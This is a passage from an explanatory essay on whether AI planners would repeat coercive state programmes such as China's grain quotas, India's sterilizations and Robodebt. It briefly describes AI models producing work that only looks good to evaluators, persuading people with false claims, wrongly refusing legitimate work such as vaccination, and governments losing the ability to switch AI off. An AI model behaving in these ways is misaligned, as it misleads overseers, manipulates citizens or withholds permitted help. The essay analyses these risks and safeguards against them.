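| Romania's Decree 770 | Wrong objective, unchecked power | No, and it could make the ban easier to enforce |

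The grain quotas are the strongest argument for AI planning. In the earlier example of two regions, a planner who knew both harvests could have collected the same total and left just over 102 kilograms per person in each, enough for everyone to survive. Today a planner could roughly estimate harvests from satellite and weather data, without relying on local officials. But the quota system explains less than half of the famine deaths, and a leader would still have had to let the AI reduce the quotas.

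Lack of knowledge was less to blame for the sparrow campaign. A current language model could easily explain that sparrows eat insects, but the biologist Zhu Xi had already warned Mao about the danger of killing them. A detailed forecast of crop losses might have been more persuasive than Zhu's warning, since Song's computer projections later impressed China's leaders, but a wrong forecast would probably have impressed them just as much.

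Song's calculations were mostly sound for the assumptions he chose. A better system might have improved on his work by varying the age at which women had children and finding that Liang Zhongtang's two-child plan could meet the target for 2000. But if the government had insisted on 700 million people by 2080, the AI would still have recommended about one child per woman. In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, Parson also asks who would define the social welfare that the system maximizes.

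In India, better AI could have corrected what officials were measured on and made the coercion worse. If officials had earned credit for the births each sterilization was likely to prevent, instead of for each sterilization, they would have had no reason to round up 60-year-old men and more reason to pursue young couples who wanted another child and so had the most to lose.

Romania's government could see from its birth figures that the decree was not working, and it tightened the rules. An accurate forecast in 1966 might have persuaded a different leader to improve childcare instead, but Ceaușescu would have found a list of pregnant women more useful because it would have helped him enforce the decree.

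These five policies are famous disasters, so they cannot show how often ignorance is the main problem in ordinary government. Better information would help with many smaller failures, such as the liver score's error about cancer, where the people in charge wanted the right answer and were willing to correct the system.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chinese officials exaggerated harvests because they feared demotion. AI agents have no salary or career to protect, so they would not exaggerate for that reason. But models can learn to produce work that only looks good to whoever evaluates it, so a planner made of AI agents could still receive false reports.

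Governments can also test an AI system in ways they could never test a human planner such as Sanjay Gandhi. They can give thousands of copies the same decision, change one detail, and see whether the answer changes. But the tests are informative only if they resemble the real job.

Human governments vary more from place to place than a single AI system would. Indian states enforced the sterilization campaign very unevenly, and researchers later learned about its effects by comparing states. If every state had followed the same AI system, a mistake could have reached all of them at once, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Officials and doctors could also refuse or delay an order, and stopping an AI-run programme might depend on whether people could still do so.

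The historical death tolls are not a direct guide to the harm an AI planner could do today. China in 1959 was so poor that a bad harvest and a rigid quota could starve millions, while many countries that use advanced AI today can import food and have plenty in storage. They also have older populations that depend on pensions and hospitals, so a planner's mistakes in those areas could do the most damage.

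## What stopped past programmes, and what would stop an AI-run one?

India's mass sterilization campaign stopped because Indira Gandhi called an election, not because her officials learned that it was failing. People outside the planning office also changed the course of coercive programmes in China, by resisting, and in Romania, by overthrowing the government. An AI planner might need far fewer people to carry out its decisions, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

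### How the coercive programmes ended

Gandhi did not have to hold an election in early 1977, because parliament had already extended its term twice. According to Outlook India, the sterilization drive stopped when she announced the vote in January, after doctors had performed most of the year's operations within six months. In March her party won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh and none of the 10 in Haryana. In Kerala, which had missed its sterilization target, the party and its allies won all 20. Voters had other grievances, including the arrests and the demolition of slums, so the sterilizations explain only part of the result. Doctors performed fewer than one million sterilizations in the following year, down from more than eight million.

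Historians still debate why Gandhi called the election, and many think she expected to win. If so, censorship may have helped end the sterilisation campaign by hiding the public's anger from her.

Chinese villagers could not vote their leaders out, but they could make the one-child limit hard to enforce. The officials who enforced it lived among the families they were punishing. After the sterilization drive of 1983, a party directive in April 1984 told officials to "open a small hole to close a large one", by permitting more second children so that they could concentrate on preventing other unauthorized births. The rural exceptions spared many couples, but they also made the policy easier to sustain. It lasted another 31 years, and the leadership ended it only when it wanted more births.

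Romanian women individually evaded Decree 770's ban on abortion. This brought the birth rate back down, but the ban stayed in place for 23 years. In December 1989 soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara. Within a week the army had changed sides and Ceaușescu had fled the capital, and the new government soon legalized abortion. If the soldiers had kept shooting, the decree might have outlasted the protests.

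### Cairo and the end of India's targets

The 1994 conference in Cairo changed governments' stated aims. Women's health organizations had argued for years that family planning should serve the people who used it, and 179 countries agreed to a programme based on informed choice. Governments could still aim for a larger or smaller population, but the programme said they should stop giving health workers quotas of clients to recruit.

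The Cairo agreement was not legally binding. China kept its one-child policy for another 21 years, and Peru introduced sterilization targets only two years after the conference. Some demographers think the change of emphasis did some harm. John Cleland and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2006 that family planning had become a lower international priority while many women in poor countries still lacked contraceptives they wanted. But donors were turning to HIV in the same years, so Cairo may not have been the main reason for the decline.

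India first removed its contraceptive targets in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and a few districts elsewhere, then dropped them nationwide in April 1996. Sterilizations fell from about 4.4 million to 3.9 million in the first year and recovered by around 2000. National surveys put the total fertility rate at 3.4 in 1992–93, 2.9 in 1998–99 and 2.0 in 2019–21. Fertility was already falling before 1996, so these figures do not show that dropping the targets reduced births, only that births could keep falling without them.

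Some Indian states brought targets back as "expected levels of achievement". Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that health workers in Gujarat faced pay cuts or dismissal if they missed them. In January that year, a single doctor sterilized 53 women in two hours at a camp in Bihar, in a school without running water, according to Outlook India. A local activist, Devika Biswas, took the case to India's Supreme Court. In 2016, two decades after national policy had officially dropped targets, the court told the government to phase out such camps within three years.

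### Rulers who no longer need people

Voters, villagers and soldiers had influence over their governments because they could do things those governments needed or feared. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take away this influence, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Elections give governments an obvious reason to treat people well, but Kulveit and colleagues think that governments' dependence on their citizens may matter more. States need people to work, pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so they have had to educate them and give them some say. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

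AI could eventually do much of this work. If AI systems produce most of a country's income, the government loses less revenue when citizens are unhealthy or badly educated. If autonomous weapons and automated surveillance keep order, the government no longer depends on soldiers who could change sides. Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes, since AI may be cheaper and more consistent than human officials, and a country that refused to use it could fall behind its rivals.

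Protecting people from poverty could also weaken their power over the government. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government supports them with payments from the profits. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer feared strikes or mutinies would risk less by ignoring the results.

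Automation could make it much more likely that nobody refuses an order. Suppose an order to sterilize people by force has to pass through 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. On average, ten would refuse, and the chance that nobody would is less than 1 in 20,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI model did the same work, each with the same 1 percent chance of refusing, and always responded alike, there would be a 99 percent chance that none refused and a 1 percent chance that they all did.

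AI will not replace all these people at the same time. A surgeon still has to perform a sterilization, whereas ordinary software can stop a family's benefits. Programmes that coerce people by withholding what they need could therefore lose their human checks long before programmes that use physical force.

A mild version of this has already happened in Australia. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had received too much welfare. The scheme often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year. The government would then demand money back.

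*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the scheme treated its debts as correct until poor people proved otherwise, which shielded the cabinet from complaints that would have overwhelmed human clerks. This is only part of the explanation, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. The government eventually agreed to refund or cancel about 1.8 billion dollars of debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic, so the danger does not depend on advanced AI.

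The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more worried about the people who control AI than about AI itself. If a small elite no longer needs workers, it has little reason to pay for their schools or support those AI has displaced. Carvalho considers this unlikely but catastrophic.

The same change might remove a motive for population programmes. Ceaușescu wanted more workers, and many governments now want more births because they need taxpayers to support pensioners. A state that relied on AI for labour and revenue would have less reason to force anyone to have a child, but also less reason to keep people alive and healthy.

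An AI-run programme would be harder to correct because it could act faster. In India, local officials needed time to organize each round of sterilizations, and voters waited two months between the announcement of the election and the vote. An AI system that ran a whole country's benefits with one objective could apply a new rule to every family in a day, leaving no unaffected region for comparison.

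### Persuasion instead of force

A planner that could talk people into complying would not need to send police to their villages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems' human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In text conversations about British policy, they moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 12.9.

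AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Under those limits, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An AI planner rewarded for changing minds would therefore gain little from being accurate.

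AI can also change what people do. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation.

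Hidden persuasion was much weaker from the start. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their opinion of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

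A government could, for example, require a session with an AI counsellor before it paid a benefit or allowed an abortion. The persuasion would also need to last longer for some decisions than for others. Someone who agrees to sterilization only has to stay persuaded until the operation, but someone who agrees to have a child may have months to reconsider before a pregnancy begins. Short-lived persuasion may therefore work better for lowering birth rates than for raising them. None of these experiments tested decisions about children, and people may be harder to persuade about those than about economic policy.

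There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has much influence outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology, yet finds no evidence of it working in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. But campaigns have to compete for attention, while a government that controls people's benefits can demand it.

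Warnings offer some protection against persuasion by chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was meant to persuade them. One version of the warning showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning also helped. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that only labelling a message as AI-generated makes no difference. A useful law would therefore make governments disclose what their chatbots are meant to achieve, not just that they are chatbots.

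### Would people and institutions push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit's describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening and organize against it, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict.

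India's election supports this objection, but Romania's decree lasted 23 years, which shows that opposition can take a long time to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist, but they claim AI would make strikes, protests and mutinies less effective. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when governments still need people and organized citizens could limit what AI systems may take over.

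Whether established institutions would survive is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded state with oil-funded countries, which depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered oil and has remained one. But it still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it is not a full test of what would happen if a state could do without them.

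Competition between AI systems might help as well. An opposition party could use its own AI to check the government's claims, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies building the best models could influence debates by deciding which positions their models argue for. Competition between countries could make things worse, because it gives governments a reason to hand more decisions to AI.

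### What developers tell their models to refuse

AI systems could also refuse orders. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order comes from Anthropic. The constitution forbids a few things under all circumstances, including helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation that undermines people's autonomy.

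A rule like this could work better than human conscience because every copy of a model would follow it. In the earlier calculation, all 1,000 copies would refuse if their training had succeeded.

But established governments, not groups seizing power, ran most of the programmes in this history, often under their own laws. A model that refused only unlawful orders would have enforced Decree 770. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether power is accountable and openly exercised, as well as whether it is legal, and OpenAI's rule about autonomy is broader still. Even so, a model might not recognize coercion if it saw only a small part of it. An AI clerk that handled one farmer's request for irrigation in 1976 would have seen that a certificate was missing, but not that the requirement was part of a national campaign.

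Companies can also change their rules, and Anthropic's constitution does not cover every specialized model the company makes. A government that wanted an obedient system could retrain a model whose weights are public.

Letting AI models refuse also carries risks. Nobody elected them, and one that wrongly refused to help with vaccination during an epidemic could cause deaths. Anthropic's answer is that when Claude objects, it should openly decline to take part, without deceiving or sabotaging anyone. People could then do the work themselves if they still knew how.

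### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring. The European Commission's *Recital 31* applies this ban to public bodies as well as companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban. The system must be meant to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that is in a setting unrelated to where the data came from.

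The EU's ban on social scoring with AI has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur), and is still in force after the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The same maximum applies to social scoring, but each member country decides how far fines apply to public authorities.

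The ban on social scoring would probably cover an AI system that rated families by how many children they had and cut off irrigation to those with low scores. It would probably not cover a registry of pregnant women, because the registry would list the women without scoring them. The ban also does not prohibit a government from giving an AI system a national birth rate target or from setting quotas for its officials.

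The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are more relevant. They include risk management and human oversight, and they cover tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. But the amendment postponed these requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the meantime, EU data law offers some protection by giving people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by machines.

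### Consent as a limit

A planner can treat consent as one value among others or as a limit that no amount of benefit can override. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for each birth it prevents and loses 10 for each forced operation. It would not forcibly sterilize someone who would otherwise have two more children, because it would gain only 2 points. But it might also count later generations, as Goodkind did in his estimate for China. If each descendant had two children, the operation would prevent two births, then four, then eight, for a total of 14 points, so the AI would go ahead. With a larger penalty, it would still go ahead once it counted enough generations. A firm limit would rule out the operation however many births it prevented.

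Such a limit would have prevented the raid on Uttawar, the forced abortions in China and the compulsory moves in Tanzania. It would not have protected China's sparrows, and it could not have applied to the grain quotas, since no state lets each person decide whether to pay tax. It therefore suits decisions about a person's body, home and family better than decisions about budgets.

It would also have to cover pressure to consent. Officials in India obtained many signatures by withholding water, rations or pay, so consent means little unless people can refuse without losing these things. Large payments to desperate people remain a hard case, though programmes could reduce the pressure by paying for lost wages and travel but not for agreeing to the procedure. Epidemics may need a narrow exception, for the reasons seen with smallpox.

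### Separate figures and independent evaluation

Totals can hide which people a programme harms. A legal group cited by Outlook India recorded that raids during the Emergency usually spared richer people, even those who were eligible for sterilization, and that some of them were released only after supplying poorer people as substitutes. These substitutions did not change the total number of operations. If officials had published separate figures by income, the pattern would have been obvious. Separate figures for different groups did expose the liver score's effect on younger patients and the bias in the American care-management software.

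A planner should also report how many people are in each group. If it discouraged births in a poor region to raise national life expectancy, as in the earlier example, people could detect this from the region's falling births. Publishing these figures is also risky, because a hostile government can use the same categories to decide whom to target.

China's birth planning commission sponsored the study that led to the claim of 400 million prevented births. Independent evaluation could have tested that claim. An AI planner would have the same conflict of interest if it estimated what would have happened without its own programme. A separate body would need access to the raw data and the power to publish its results without the planner's permission.

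But measuring a policy's effects cannot show whether the policy is right. If Goodkind is correct about the 1990s, an honest evaluator would have reported that China's heavy fines reduced births.

### Trials before scale

A small trial would probably have exposed the harm from killing China's sparrows or moving Tanzania's farmers, but not the slow decline of Prussia's spruce forests. A trial can also measure the wrong thing. If India had tested its sterilization campaign for six months, the number of operations would have looked like a success, and parents' refusal to vaccinate their children would have appeared only later. So people running a trial should decide in advance which harms to look for, and keep looking after it ends. An AI planner could make trials easier by comparing many small changes at once, but it should leave some areas unchanged long enough to reveal slow effects.

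### Appeal and exit

In a sense, the man at Uttawar who pleaded with the doctor was making an appeal, but the doctor could not resist the police. An appeal protects people only if the person who hears it has no target to meet and can resist those who do. It also has to suspend the decision while it is heard, since nobody can give back a liver or reliably reverse a sterilization.

Individual appeals may not stop a bad policy, either. In 2017 a member of an Australian tribunal ruled several times that Robodebt's averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings and kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years. A better rule would automatically suspend a whole programme once a set share of appeals succeeded. Because few people appeal, someone should also review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

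Exit means being able to leave a programme without losing anything essential. Women in Matlab could do this, but Tanzanian farmers who tried to stay outside the new villages risked losing famine relief.

A society also needs to be able to end an AI-run programme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a government may keep the legal power to switch off an AI system while losing the ability to manage without it. If an AI system paid every pension and scheduled every operation, switching it off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on. The paper recommends independent backup systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and tested procedures for taking over from the AI. A ministry could practise by running its services without AI for a week each year.

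All of this costs money and gives up some of the benefits of AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and governments will try harder to get around them the more valuable the forbidden uses are. They recommend tracking how much of policymaking, legal work and policing AI has taken over, so that people can notice the change while they can still reverse it. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.
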